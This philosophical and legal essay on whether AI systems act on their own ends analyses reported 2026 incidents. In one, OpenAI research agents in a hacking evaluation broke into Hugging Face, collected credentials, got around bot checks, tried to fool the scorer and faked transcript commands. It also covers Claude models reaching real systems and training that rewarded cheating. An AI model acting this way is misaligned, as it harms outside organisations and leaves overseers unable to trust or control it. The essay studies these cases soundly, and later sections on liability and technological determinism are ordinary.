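| Motive found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
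| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the system had to assign each agent one main motive, it assigned the scorer to about 60 per cent and solutions or records to about 30 per cent. These figures are weak evidence by themselves. The two leading motives overlap, because an agent might want another's records to learn about the scorer. The investigators did not have time to check the labels carefully, and the system was GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of which had taken part in the attack.

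The agents' situation gives better support. Many had already decided that their tasks were impossible, so they had little reason to search for a solution. They could calculate the flag at any time but lacked a way past the scorer.

In fact, OpenAI's version of the test did not examine transcripts, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated on the first night. Knowing how the game really awarded points is enough to explain the racing boat's circling, but these agents' behaviour makes sense only in light of the rules they expected. An observer going by the real rules would have predicted that the agents would submit their flags and stop, and would have needed to know what they had inferred from the paper to predict days of further effort. By Dennett's standard, it is useful to describe a system in terms of beliefs and aims in a case like this.

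### The case for self-direction

No person specified the agents' methods. OpenAI did not tell them to form a group or attack a company, and their instructions ruled out most of what they did. They also changed their methods when something blocked them. For example, when Hugging Face rejected some of them as bots, they looked for ways around the check. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, a few began to sign their messages cryptographically. They also developed rules for "holds" and "vetoes" to avoid disrupting each other's work.

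A misread instruction does not explain the attack. Wijk and colleagues checked transcripts for this and found no agent that thought the attack was part of its task. Several agents wrote that it was not. One reasoned, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it."

The agents' sacrifices are even harder to trace to the evaluation, which gave each agent its own task and did not ask it to help others. Yet the group's experiments often depended on a volunteer that might ruin its own run. One volunteer received permission to go ahead if it accepted "permadeath". Other agents persuaded one that still had a very large budget to finish early so that they could learn more about the scorer. An agent that aimed only for its own passing score would have no reason to make these sacrifices. For some of these agents, helping the group may have become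 an end in itself.

However, the volunteers usually gave up less than they seemed to. Many believed they had already spoiled their chances by seeing a flag they were not supposed to have, and one called its utility "maybe already near zero". The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment removed its own version minutes before submitting its work, because the experiment might have prevented it from passing.

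### The case for latent properties

OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents through an official tool. In rare cases during training, agents had improvised their own channels when the tool was switched off, and training had reinforced this. In one of the training runs behind the model, more serious unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with agents that were not supposed to have it, rose sharply.

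Training had rewarded cheating too. One agent had to recreate a software library that it was not allowed to see. It found a way to read the original, copied it exactly and received a reward. Another had to give a post on a mock social media site a particular timestamp, but the site had no way to set one. It took control of the machine, changed the timestamp directly and was also rewarded.

This history seems similar to CoinRun, where running right and getting the coin went together until somebody moved the coin. In training with the official tool, helping other agents and earning a reward usually went together. On the message board, an agent that helped others could lose its own result, and some agents still helped. The model probably had this tendency before July, when circumstances revealed it. If so, the apparent loyalty to the group was both a learned goal that nobody had set and a latent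 property.

Copies of one network may arrive at the same plan separately, so coordination among them is less surprising than it would be among strangers. Two agents appear to have invented personal mailboxes independently, about five hours apart, and new agents often understood messages too terse for an outsider. The cooperation was also far from perfect. One agent announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and by 13 July the group still had no general method of fooling the scorer.

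The conditions of the test mattered as well. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22 per cent of all 898 tasks but 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on the board. Agents could also become more likely to join the board the longer they reasoned. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments after the incident, the models' tendency to break into outside systems could fall to less than 1 per cent of its earlier level when they ran with the software and standing instructions of OpenAI's commercial products. Such a fall is hard to explain if the agents had a fixed aim that they would pursue in any setting.

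The agents' persistence therefore supports both readings. It kept them working towards one end through many obstacles, but OpenAI had deliberately trained it into them. The clearest limit on their autonomy is that the transcripts do not show any agent examining the aim of passing the test and replacing it with another. A few agents did restrain themselves. One called the attack malicious and stayed out of it, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher because it would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). These agents could weigh one consideration against another, but both considerations may well have come from training.

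### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar cases in its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, states that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the models included Mythos 5 and an internal research model. According to GovTech, neither Anthropic nor the organisations had noticed at the time.

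Tarre (2026) explains in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude might have reached the internet and found the three incidents in six of them. Each model was doing a hacking exercise and had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but an outside partner's test environment had a live connection. Valverde (2026) reports in *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* that the company blamed a misunderstanding with this partner and did not think the models had deliberately tried to escape.

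Misconfiguration explains more in Anthropic's case than in OpenAI's. If a Claude model believed its instructions, it thought it was attacking a fictional target, as the exercise required. OpenAI's agents had to get through barriers to reach Hugging Face, and some wrote that they had no permission to be there. But the misconfiguration, an open connection, explains only how a model could reach a real system, not why it would carry on if it saw good evidence that its target was real.

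The six runs were about one in 23,500 of those Anthropic reviewed. This rate does not measure how readily Claude would attack a real organisation, since many of the other runs may never have encountered one.

### Sociotechnical blindness

When Anthropic blames a misconfiguration, it at least draws attention to something people did. Johnson and Verdicchio (2017) complain in *Reframing AI Discourse* that talk of autonomous AI usually leaves people out. They distinguish a computational artefact, such as a program or a robot, from an AI system, which also includes the people and institutions that build, launch, monitor and use the artefact. They accept that an artefact can have operational autonomy but worry that people outside the field hear "autonomous" and think of human freedom.

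They call this mistake "sociotechnical blindness", a failure to see the people and decisions that make an AI system what it is. Their charge fits the bare statement that AI agents attacked Hugging Face, which leaves out what OpenAI's people did. They chose to train for persistence, and their training process rewarded cheating they had not detected. They used a test whose creators estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets were impossible to exploit as intended. They gave supposedly isolated agents access to the same store, and on 27 June they let the run continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that the company failed to act on several warning signs. By late June at the latest, someone had noticed the tendency, although OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response had not grasped its significance.

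Johnson and Verdicchio also make a stronger claim, that the behaviour of these artefacts "is in the control of the humans that design them". They argue that a machine's program and physical parts limit how much it can surprise people. A robot vacuum cleaner may take an unpredictable path across the floor but cannot fly, and a Microsoft chatbot learned racial slurs from Twitter users but not how to use internet banking.

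They reject a scenario by the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro for the same reason. In his scenario, a chess robot breaks into computers and robs banks to get resources for playing chess. They reply that a chess robot would be directed at playing chess, and that if it could do anything else, somebody must have given it the necessary parts and instructions.

The events of July 2026 are an imperfect test of this reply, because OpenAI's agents were supposed to be hacking something. Johnson and Verdicchio are right that people had to supply the agents' abilities, which OpenAI did through tools and training. But this limit is reassuring only if the abilities supplied are narrow. A vacuum cleaner can do very little with its wheels and brushes, while an agent that can write and run programs may be able to do most things that a computer can do. When OpenAI gave its agents such general abilities, it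 also gave them the ability to break into Hugging Face, without anyone having to specify it.

Omohundro's scenario was partly right. The agents broke into computers and collected credentials in pursuit of a fairly modest goal. But he also expected such a machine to protect itself, and some of these agents gave up their own runs.

### The reply from Chan and colleagues

In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) quote the sentence about designers' control as an example of the view they oppose. They share the concern about sociotechnical blindness but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that people who assume an AI system cannot have agency will not recognise when they are giving up their own agency to one.

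"Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems" treats agency as a matter of degree and names four features that tend to increase it. A system has more agency if it can reach a goal without being told how, if it affects the world with no person in between, if it acts as though it is pursuing a measurable objective, and if its decisions build on one another over a long period. A factory robot may work for weeks without an operator and still lack agency in this sense, because it does one job in one place.

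The ExploitGym agents had all four features to a high degree. OpenAI gave them goals without specifying every step, let some of them run for days, and did not have anyone approve each action. It gave them control through a series of reasonable-looking choices about how to run a test, each of which left them a little more to decide, rather than through a single decision to let them loose on the internet.

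Chan and colleagues separate agency from responsibility. An employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm, so calling a system an agent does not by itself excuse the company behind it, whatever the law eventually says about liability for AI.

Johnson and Verdicchio could still point out that OpenAI's staff were able to stop the run on 27 June and chose not to, so they seem to have left their control unused rather than lost it. That is a fair point about June, but on 11 July the people who could have stopped the attack did not know it was happening, so designers may be able to switch a machine off without controlling what it does.

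The reply is less helpful on whether the agents' strategy was their own. The four features measure how much people have delegated, and the first assumes that designers or operators provided the goal. Someone could agree that the agents had a great deal of agency in this sense and still attribute the whole attack to training and a badly designed test.

### Experiments that could separate the readings

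OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model after the incident, so Wijk and colleagues could not question it. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use it either. If OpenAI restored the model or trained a similar one, investigators could repeat the test in a properly sealed environment and change one thing at a time.

They could begin by telling the agents, truthfully, that the scorer checks only the flag. Agents that wanted only to pass should then submit the flags they had calculated and stop. If they kept collecting credentials anyway, wanting to pass would not fully explain their behavior.

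Testing the agents' apparent wish to help other agents requires a different experiment. Investigators could remove the message board, so that a habit of answering messages would not be triggered, and leave only unfamiliar ways to help, such as putting a useful file where another agent would find it. If agents still found ways to help, even to their own disadvantage, that would be better evidence that they pursued helping as an end in itself.

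Another version of the test could let agents report, without penalty, that a task was impossible. In July very few agents considered alerting a human to the hacking, and none did. Some wrote that they had no way to report it, though they did not look for one. If most agents reported that the task was impossible instead of hacking when they had that option, the test itself would deserve much of the blame for the attack.

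Training records could show where the behaviour came from. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The August investigation addressed none of these questions. It also had to rely on transcripts that agents had sometimes altered. At least 96 transcripts contained faked commands or results, although all the fakes the investigators found were small and obvious.

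OpenAI can already make one useful comparison. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found what the earlier agents had left in the package store and used it to regain administrator control. If the second model's training rewarded the same kinds of cheating, those rewards may have caused both incidents. If it didn't, investigators would have to look for another cause among the things the models shared, such as their general ability or the impossible tasks.

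## European product liability law: when a product goes on learning

A court has to decide who pays for an injury, even if investigators need better experiments to establish why a machine behaved as it did. The maker of a ladder normally pays if the ladder breaks because of a hidden flaw in the metal, but not if a neighbour takes the ladder and burgles a house with it, because the neighbour's deliberate act breaks the chain of causes. A machine that learns a harmful routine after its sale resembles the flawed ladder in some ways and the neighbour in others, and its maker would save a lot of money if courts treated it like the neighbour.

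The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024) applies the same rules to machines that learn as to a ladder. It replaces rules from 1985 and imposes liability without fault. An injured person must prove that a product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless.

Under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), software now counts as a product. According to the directive's recitals, its opening explanatory paragraphs, this includes software that customers use over the internet, and a company that provides an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Mere source code and e-books count as information, which is not a product.

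The new rules apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", but the directive repealed the old rules from that day and kept them only for products marketed earlier, so neither set of rules would have covered a robot that first went on sale on 9 December. The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed the wording to "after 8 December".

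Each member state must also pass its own law to implement the directive. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that Germany published its law on 27 October. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), published a week later, lists only Hungary and Croatia as finished, not Germany, and reports no significant progress in 13 other states.

### When learning makes a product defective

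A product is defective if it lacks the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The standard is what the public at large is entitled to expect, not what a particular buyer hoped for. Article 7 lists nine circumstances for courts to consider, including the effect of any ability to go on learning after the product reaches the market.

According to recital 32, people may legitimately expect a product's software to be designed to prevent hazardous behaviour. A maker that gives a product "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should therefore remain liable when that behaviour causes harm, with little room to argue that nobody programmed the product to behave that way. However, a recital only guides interpretation, and Article 7 makes learning one circumstance among several, so courts will have to decide how much weight to give learning.

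### A robot that leaves washing on the stairs

Suppose that in January 2027 a company sells a robot that tidies rooms. The robot keeps learning in the customer's home from a score that rewards finished work and penalises time taken. By summer it has learned to leave the things it collects upstairs in a pile on the top step, so that it can carry everything down in one trip. Nobody programmed this, and the robot never did it in the factory. One night the owner trips over the pile and breaks her wrist.

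A broken wrist is damage under the directive. A warning in the manual that the robot can develop new habits does not make an unsafe robot safe. If the owner presents a plausible claim, the court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence, such as the robot's records. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the robot was defective. If technical complexity still makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the court also presumes one once the owner shows that it is likely. She does not have to explain how the robot's network works. The company may try to rebut either presumption.

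The company would probably also argue that the robot had no such routine when it left the factory. This defence can work for a ladder, whose maker is not liable for a crack caused by the buyer driving over it. But Article 11 withdraws the defence when the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control, and a product normally stays within that control for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. Recital 50 specifically mentions machine-learning algorithms. The argument would therefore almost certainly fail if the company can still update the robot. If it no longer can, the owner could reply that the real defect was the robot's freedom to learn such routines, which it already had when she bought it.

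The company would gain little by comparing its robot to the burgling neighbour. Under Article 13, a third party's act that contributed to the damage does not reduce a maker's liability for a defective product, and the recitals describe that third party as a person. However, the court could reduce or refuse the owner's compensation if she had carelessly failed to install an update that would have stopped the piling.

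### Defects that nobody could have discovered

The company has a better defence, known as the development risk defence, if it can prove that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This is close to the last of the five questions, whether examination beforehand could have predicted the result, but the directive assumes an examiner with the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of what the company knew. By that standard, the builder of a hunting engine would probably have lost the defence once Maxwell published his stability condition, even if the builder had not read the paper.

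Article 11's special rule for software does not remove this defence, so a company that cannot argue that the defect arose later may still argue that nobody could have discovered it. It is less clear when the defect must have been undiscoverable. Article 11 refers to knowledge when the product reached the market "or" during the period in which the manufacturer controlled it, while recital 52 mentions only the period of control. On the stricter reading, a company that can update its robots must show that the defect stayed undiscoverable throughout the period of control. It would struggle to do so if another customer had already reported washing piled on the stairs.

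Member states may keep existing laws that deny makers this defence, or deny it for particular kinds of product if the public interest justifies doing so. Hungary, for example, has limited the defence for pharmaceuticals, according to Eversheds Sutherland. The injured owner's chances of compensation could therefore depend on where she lives.

The outcome also depends on how the court describes the defect. If the defect is the habit of piling washing on the top step, the company can truthfully say that no examination in January would have found it, because the robot had not yet learned it. If the defect is that nothing prevented the robot from learning dangerous habits, any competent engineer in 2027 would know about the problem, since OpenAI's circling boat had shown a decade earlier that a carelessly chosen score can produce unwanted behaviour. Recital 32 supports the broader description.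 Taken to the extreme, though, that description would make every learning product defective, because nobody can guarantee that such a product will never learn something harmful, so a court would still have to ask what safeguards people were entitled to expect.

Learning can also extend the time limit for a claim. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product reached the market, which for this robot would be January 2037. But under recital 40, continuous learning can bring about a "substantial modification", and the modified product then counts as reaching the market when the change occurs. A change is substantial if it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the maker's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard or increases the risk. (Product-safety law may set a different test.) If the robot changed that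 much in 2035, the law would in effect treat it as a new product, and a company would be liable for it until 2045.

### Harm outside the directive

The directive covers death, injury, damage to property unless it is used only for work, and damage to data that is not used for work at all. It does not cover purely financial loss or breaches of privacy. Only natural persons can claim, so a company in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on other law. A maker is not liable if it proves that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service, which could exclude many accidents during testing.

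The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that recent incidents involving AI agents have intensified the debate over who should be responsible for harm, including harm that occurs before a product's commercial release. Members of the European Parliament were still divided in October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which the manufacturer is held liable, and called for a law that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in its AI Act.

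Britain may adopt similar rules for AI. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) reports that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, opened a consultation in October on treating AI systems as products.

### Electronic persons

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine other ways of dealing with damage caused by robots, including compulsory insurance, compensation funds and, in the long run, a special legal status. Under that status, the most sophisticated autonomous robots might become "electronic persons", responsible for making good the damage they caused.

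Companies are legal persons too and can owe money without having minds, so making a robot an "electronic person" is less strange than it sounds. But a company usually has income and assets, while a robot would have only the money somebody put into its account. If the household robot were an electronic person, its owner would claim against that account. If the account held less than her treatment cost, she would have to pay the difference unless she could also sue the maker. Manufacturers could easily have used the status to limit what they pay.

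More than 150 experts in AI, law and ethics objected to legal personality for robots in a 2018 open letter, partly because they thought the proposal overestimated what robots could do. The Commission never proposed the status. In October 2020 the Parliament itself took the opposite position in a resolution on liability for AI, reasoning that these systems did not need legal personality because the harm they cause nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them.

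The AI Act of 2024 nevertheless defines an AI system partly in terms of independence, as a machine-based system that works "with varying levels of autonomy", "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. Autonomy here means operational autonomy, or some independence from human involvement, and adaptiveness means learning while in use. Because of the word "may", a system that stops learning before release can still count as AI.

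The definition also covers "implicit" objectives, and a recital adds that a system's objectives may differ from its intended purpose. The CoinRun agent, which ran past its coin, would fit that description well. But the Act places duties on the people and companies that develop, supply or use a system, not on the system itself.

### The responsibility gap

Lawmakers can require a company to pay without deciding whether it deserves blame. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that nobody deserves blame for what some machines do. People traditionally hold a maker or operator responsible for a machine because that person can predict and control what it will do. Matthias thought this reasoning does not apply to machines that learn in use, because "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them (quoted in Calderonio, *The Start Button Problem*, 2025).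 He concluded that society must either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a "responsibility gap".

Some philosophers accept that the gap exists. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. He argued that if such a weapon committed a war crime, it would be unfair to blame its programmer or the officer who sent it out, and pointless to punish the machine. He concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

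Others think people can close the responsibility gap. Sven Nyholm points out that machines usually work under human supervision, and that responsibility can lie with those who set a machine's goals and can watch or stop it. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish several gaps, since deciding whom to blame is a different problem from getting officials to explain themselves to the public. They propose designing systems so that people keep meaningful control.

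A few philosophers doubt that there is a special responsibility gap. Daniel Tigard argues that responsibility includes more than blame, and that people can still demand answers and repairs when a machine does harm. Peter Königs asks those who believe in the gap to say exactly when it occurs and why it would matter.

Calderonio bases human responsibility on the need for someone to start the machine. He imagines an automated factory where a person presses a button to start work on each car. One day a part is missing, and instead of stopping, the robots make a substitute out of other parts and finish a car that nobody designed. Calderonio denies that the robots decided to do this, because they were following a program that had made them adaptable from the beginning. He also admits that it may be too much to hold the person who pressed the button entirely responsible. That admission weakens his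 argument considerably. The machine depends on a person to start it, but that person may know less about the robots than anyone else in the factory. Waiting for a signal also does not rule out being an agent, since a sprinter waits for one too.

A better answer to Matthias uses the broad description of the household robot's defect. Although the company could not foresee a pile of washing on that particular step, it could foresee that some of its robots would learn things nobody had checked, and it sold them anyway. Similarly, someone who lets off fireworks in a crowd does not need to know who will be hurt to deserve blame.

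This leaves cases where the company took every reasonable precaution and the robot still did harm. Perhaps nobody deserves blame then, but the same is true when a ladder breaks despite careful manufacture and inspection, and people usually call that an accident. Matthias would need to show that learning machines create a worse problem than an increase in accidents.

Because liability under the directive doesn't depend on fault, a company usually has to pay for harm caused by a defective product even if it isn't to blame. The development risk defence is a partial exception. A company that proves nobody could have discovered the defect doesn't have to pay, for much the same reason that Matthias thought it shouldn't be blamed. The robot's owner, whose wrist was broken, then gets no compensation under the directive.

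### Van de Poel on machines that lose their values

Even if the gap is no wider in principle, learning machines may produce more surprises than other machines do. Van de Poel (2023), in *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, argues that they do and that they are harder to control. He says AI systems contain artificial agents that can adjust their own behaviour without human intervention (autonomy), affect their surroundings and pick up signals from them (interactivity), and change how they work in response to those signals (adaptivity).

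Van de Poel names three causes of unintended consequences. People may take too little care, they may lack knowledge that reasonable care would not have given them, or the outcome may be indeterminate because it depends on future events and choices. Designers can reduce the first by working more carefully, but he thinks the other two affect AI systems more than older technologies.

The household robot shows the difference between behaviour that is unknown and behaviour that is not yet settled. AlphaGo was already disposed to play move 37 before its match with Lee Sedol, but nobody knew it. The robot had no disposition in January to pile washing on the top step. Whether it would develop one depended on the layout of the house, the amount of washing and how the owner reacted the first few times.

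In van de Poel's terms, the robot "disembodied" a value, meaning that it originally served the value but adapted so that it no longer did so under normal circumstances. It was safe on the stairs when it arrived and became unsafe by learning. Its score rewarded speed and contained nothing about the stairs, so learning could erode its safe behaviour there without the robot considering safety and rejecting it. A machine can therefore stop serving one of its makers' purposes without having revised its ends in the way that full autonomy requires.

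Van de Poel doubts that engineers could prevent this by giving machines moral reasoning, because nobody yet understands moral reasoning well enough and the added complexity might produce more unintended consequences. He prefers to keep the machine's development under human control by building in "meta-values", such as transparency and reversibility, that the system cannot unlearn. For instance, the robot could store earlier versions of itself so that the company could find out when the piling began and restore the version from before. This would not undo the injury to the owner's wrist, and van de Poel accepts that no such scheme will prevent every unintended consequence. He regards the use of AI in society as an experiment that people should be able to correct.

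Probably none of this amounts to a difference in kind. Van de Poel writes that his three characteristics set AI systems apart from other engineering systems, and that traditionally only a system's human agents had such properties. But his conclusions are comparative. He finds AI systems *more* prone to unintended consequences and *harder* to control, and he grants that older systems also change over time in ways that affect what they do.

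The characteristics do not separate AI from other technology either. A steam-engine governor responds to its surroundings and adjusts the valve without human help. It fails van de Poel's test only if adapting means changing the rule of response itself, and Samuel's checkers program already did that in the 1950s. Van de Poel also counts older, rule-based programs as AI, though many of them learn nothing after release. The distinction he needs is between machines that keep changing in use and machines that do not, and both groups include AI systems.

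Even that distinction may be a matter of degree. The robot did not pile up washing when it left the factory, but it may already have been disposed to learn to do so in any house with stairs and a lot of laundry. The company could in principle have discovered this latent property by running a copy of the robot in a copy of the house. Van de Poel leaves open whether a learning system's future is indeterminate or only unknown. He adds that if people could predict how such a system would develop, they would not need to build it to learn.

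The company cannot reproduce every customer's home in its tests, so testing before the sale will reveal less about this robot than about a ladder. The company can learn the rest only by monitoring its robots in customers' homes, and the directive gives it a financial reason to do so as long as it can still send them updates.

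## Power networks and "normal technology": whether technology as a whole directs itself

Liability law assumes that a robot's maker has a choice about what to build. The maker might answer that it had very little choice, because competitors were already selling robots that learn and nobody would have bought one that didn't. Some philosophers make a far more general claim, that technology as a whole follows its own course and people mostly go along with it.

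The claim that technology as a whole directs itself is different from the claim that a particular machine does. Technology could be beyond anyone's control even if no machine were cleverer than a hammer, as long as nobody could stop people from making more and better hammers. A machine could also form its own ends in a society that carefully decided which machines to build. Evidence that nobody is steering technology is therefore not evidence that any machine is steering itself. The two claims become more closely related once machines help to develop new technology, as AI systems have begun to do.

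### Ellul's account of technique

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul argued in *La Technique* (1954), published in English as *The Technological Society*, that modern technology had escaped human direction. For Ellul, a technique is any regular method of reaching a particular end, so the word covers bookkeeping and police work as well as machinery. Heystee (2023) explains in *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique* that people have always had techniques, such as striking a flint to make a spark. But in earlier societies techniques were few and spread slowly, and people fitted them into their existing way of life. Ellul thought this changed around 1800, when population growth, a suitable economy and several other conditions happened to coincide. Since then people have looked for the most efficient method in every field, and Ellul calls all those methods together "technique", in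 the singular.

Ellul argues that once somebody has calculated which method is most efficient, the choice is automatic, just as nobody decides whether four is greater than three. Methods also multiply, because each new one creates problems that only further methods can solve. More productive machines required new ways of selling goods, then cities full of workers and buyers, then town planning and mass entertainment to make the cities bearable. The methods come to depend on each other, so people cannot keep the ones they like and drop the rest. They also spread to every country and every part of life. Technique finally becomes autonomous, by which Ellul means that politics, economics and morality no longer limit it, and people judge a method only by its efficiency.

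Ellul often writes as if technique were a creature that demands and forbids things. Heystee says Ellul does not mean this literally, since technique exists only in what people and machines do. The "autonomy" Ellul describes is therefore closer to the CoinRun agent's habit of running to the right, which directed the agent's behaviour although nobody had chosen it. It is not the ability to form and revise ends.

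Ellul's claim that nuclear research had to pass through the atomic bomb before it could produce nuclear power is a weak example. The first reactor ran in Chicago in December 1942, more than two and a half years before the first bomb exploded, and governments gave priority to the bomb because they were at war. Reactors can make plutonium for bombs, and this technical link made the bomb possible, but people still had to decide to build it.

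### Winner on ends that people fit to their means

In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the American political theorist Langdon Winner asked why technology so often looks out of control. Van de Poel reports in *Three philosophical perspectives on the relation between technology and society* that Winner traced this appearance to people's misconception of technology, whereas Ellul thought that autonomy was part of technology's essence.

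Winner also observed what he called "reverse adaptation" in organisations. People normally think they start with an end and then look for the means, but in reverse adaptation they adjust the end to suit the means they already have. An organisation with expensive equipment may look for a new mission to keep it in use, or encourage the public to need what it supplies. It may also try to control its market, influence its regulators, or find a crisis that justifies its expansion.

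This gives Ellul's claim a mechanism that historians can look for by asking who changed a goal, when, and what that person stood to gain.

### Momentum in electric power networks

*Networks of Power* (1983), by the historian Thomas Hughes, compares how the United States, Germany and Britain built their electricity supply between 1880 and 1930. The comparison is a good test of whether technology directs itself, because engineers in all three countries had much the same knowledge and could buy much the same equipment. If technical calculation settled everything, Chicago, Berlin and London should have ended up with similar networks at about the same time.

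Electricity supply developed differently in Chicago, Berlin and London. In Chicago, Samuel Insull merged small companies into one that supplied the city from a few very large power stations. In Berlin, a private company worked under a contract that gave the city government a share of the income and considerable influence. London's local authorities guarded their independence, and Parliament's rules favoured small suppliers. Shortly before the First World War, Greater London still had 65 electricity suppliers, working at ten different frequencies.

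Ellul could reply that London was only late. In 1926 Parliament created a board to build a national grid, and large stations took over there too. But if he treats every difference between cities as one that the pursuit of efficiency will eventually remove, it is hard to say what evidence could count against his theory. Whether a station is efficient also depends on the standard used. Large stations produced cheaper electricity, while small ones left control with local voters. Londoners could calculate what local control cost them, but that would not settle whether it was worth the money.

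Reverse adaptation is easy to find in the same history. A power company could not store much electricity, so it needed enough equipment to meet demand in the busiest hour, and that equipment cost nearly as much idle as it did running. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a station can supply 1,000 kilowatts and costs $240 a day to own.

| Customers | Hours at full output | Kilowatt-hours sold per day | Cost of the station per kilowatt-hour |
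|---|---|---|---|
| Evening lighting only | 5 | 5,000 | 4.8 cents |
| Lighting, factories and trams | 15 | 15,000 | 1.6 cents |

Insull therefore looked for customers who would use electricity when people did not need lamps, and offered them low rates. He had equipment and was looking for uses for it. The tram company got cheap power as a result, so fitting ends to means need not harm anyone.

As the networks grew, more people came to depend on them. Investors had lent money for equipment that would take decades to pay for itself. Manufacturers had built factories for one type of generator, universities had opened departments to train electrical engineers, and regulators had written rules around the existing companies. Hughes compared the result to the momentum of a moving body. The equipment and organisations are its mass, the rate of growth is its speed, and the goals of the people involved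 give it a direction. A network is fairly easy to redirect at first but becomes harder to redirect as it matures.

Hughes wrote that such systems acquire momentum without becoming autonomous, although observers often mistake momentum for autonomy. The momentum comes from people with something to lose, and a system changes direction when enough of them come under pressure. In a 1994 essay he gave the example of American cars. After the oil embargo of 1973, expensive petrol led drivers to buy small imported cars, which hurt Detroit's manufacturers. Environmental campaigners won laws on pollution and fuel use that these companies had opposed, and the companies' engineers designed smaller and cleaner cars.

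He also described a dam at Muscle Shoals in Alabama, which the American government began building during the First World War to power the production of nitrates for explosives. The war ended before the dam was finished, and politicians argued for years about what to do with it. Henry Ford offered to buy it. In 1933 it became part of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public body that supplied the region with electricity. Once the dam existed, somebody had to find a use for it, but its existence did not determine which one.

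A follower of Ellul could say that the difference between momentum and autonomy matters little in practice, since one town or one engineer can't stop the network in either case. That may be true for the engineer. But campaigners can use Hughes's account to decide where to apply pressure, and in the case of cars, campaigners succeeded.

Better understanding can also make a single machine look less autonomous. In *The Limits of Artificial Agency*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson reports a pilot study in which people understood a humanoid robot better, and saw it as less autonomous, when its workings were more transparent. The results are preliminary and concern people's perceptions of the robot, not its abilities.

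### Heystee on technology already out of control

Heystee uses Ellul to criticise those who warn about a future superintelligence, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the Center for AI Safety. Heystee calls something "out of control" if it acts against human interests or purposes and there is no obvious way to bring it back in line with them. By this definition, a society organised around efficiency is already out of control.

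Heystee argues that those who issue the warnings make three mistakes. First, they expect an identifiable machine that somebody could confine or switch off, although technique is spread throughout society. Second, they assume that people can steer AI's development, when each step is mostly a response to a problem that an earlier step created. For example, companies needed software that could recognise images and process language because earlier technology had produced more data than people could handle. Third, they place the danger in the future. Heystee is willing to believe that a rogue AI would be a serious threat, but thinks talking about it persuades people that they are still in charge today.

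Heystee does not call technique "rogue", because a rogue machine opposes people and technique does not. Schools and workplaces teach people to want what is efficient, and those who prefer an inefficient life end up at the margins, where they have little influence. This is perceptive, but if people have come to want what technique provides, it is no longer obvious that technique acts against their purposes, as the definition requires. Heystee needs to say which human purposes count, and why people's current purposes do not.

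Even if Heystee is right, losing control of something does not give it a goal of its own. A crowd leaving a stadium can crush people even though everyone in it only wants to get home, and that doesn't mean the crowd wanted to hurt them. Heystee also accepts, following Ellul, that people could change society's direction if enough of them took a stand, which is close to Hughes's view of momentum.

In 2023 Heystee wrote that no particular machine had yet defied people in a significant way. That claim is harder to maintain now that OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face. But those agents were the kind of danger Heystee thought others overemphasised, because they were identifiable models that their owner could deactivate. Heystee could fairly answer that deactivating one model does not remove the reasons a company had for building it.

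### Van de Poel's three views

Van de Poel sorts this debate into three views. Determinists such as Ellul hold that technology develops by its own laws and determines what society becomes. Optimists can be determinists too, if they think technology brings progress whether or not anyone chooses it. Constructivists, whose view has been common among philosophers since the 1980s, see technology as a human product that people can shape by their values. Van de Poel prefers the third, co-evolutionary view, in which technology and society change each other and neither fully determines the other.

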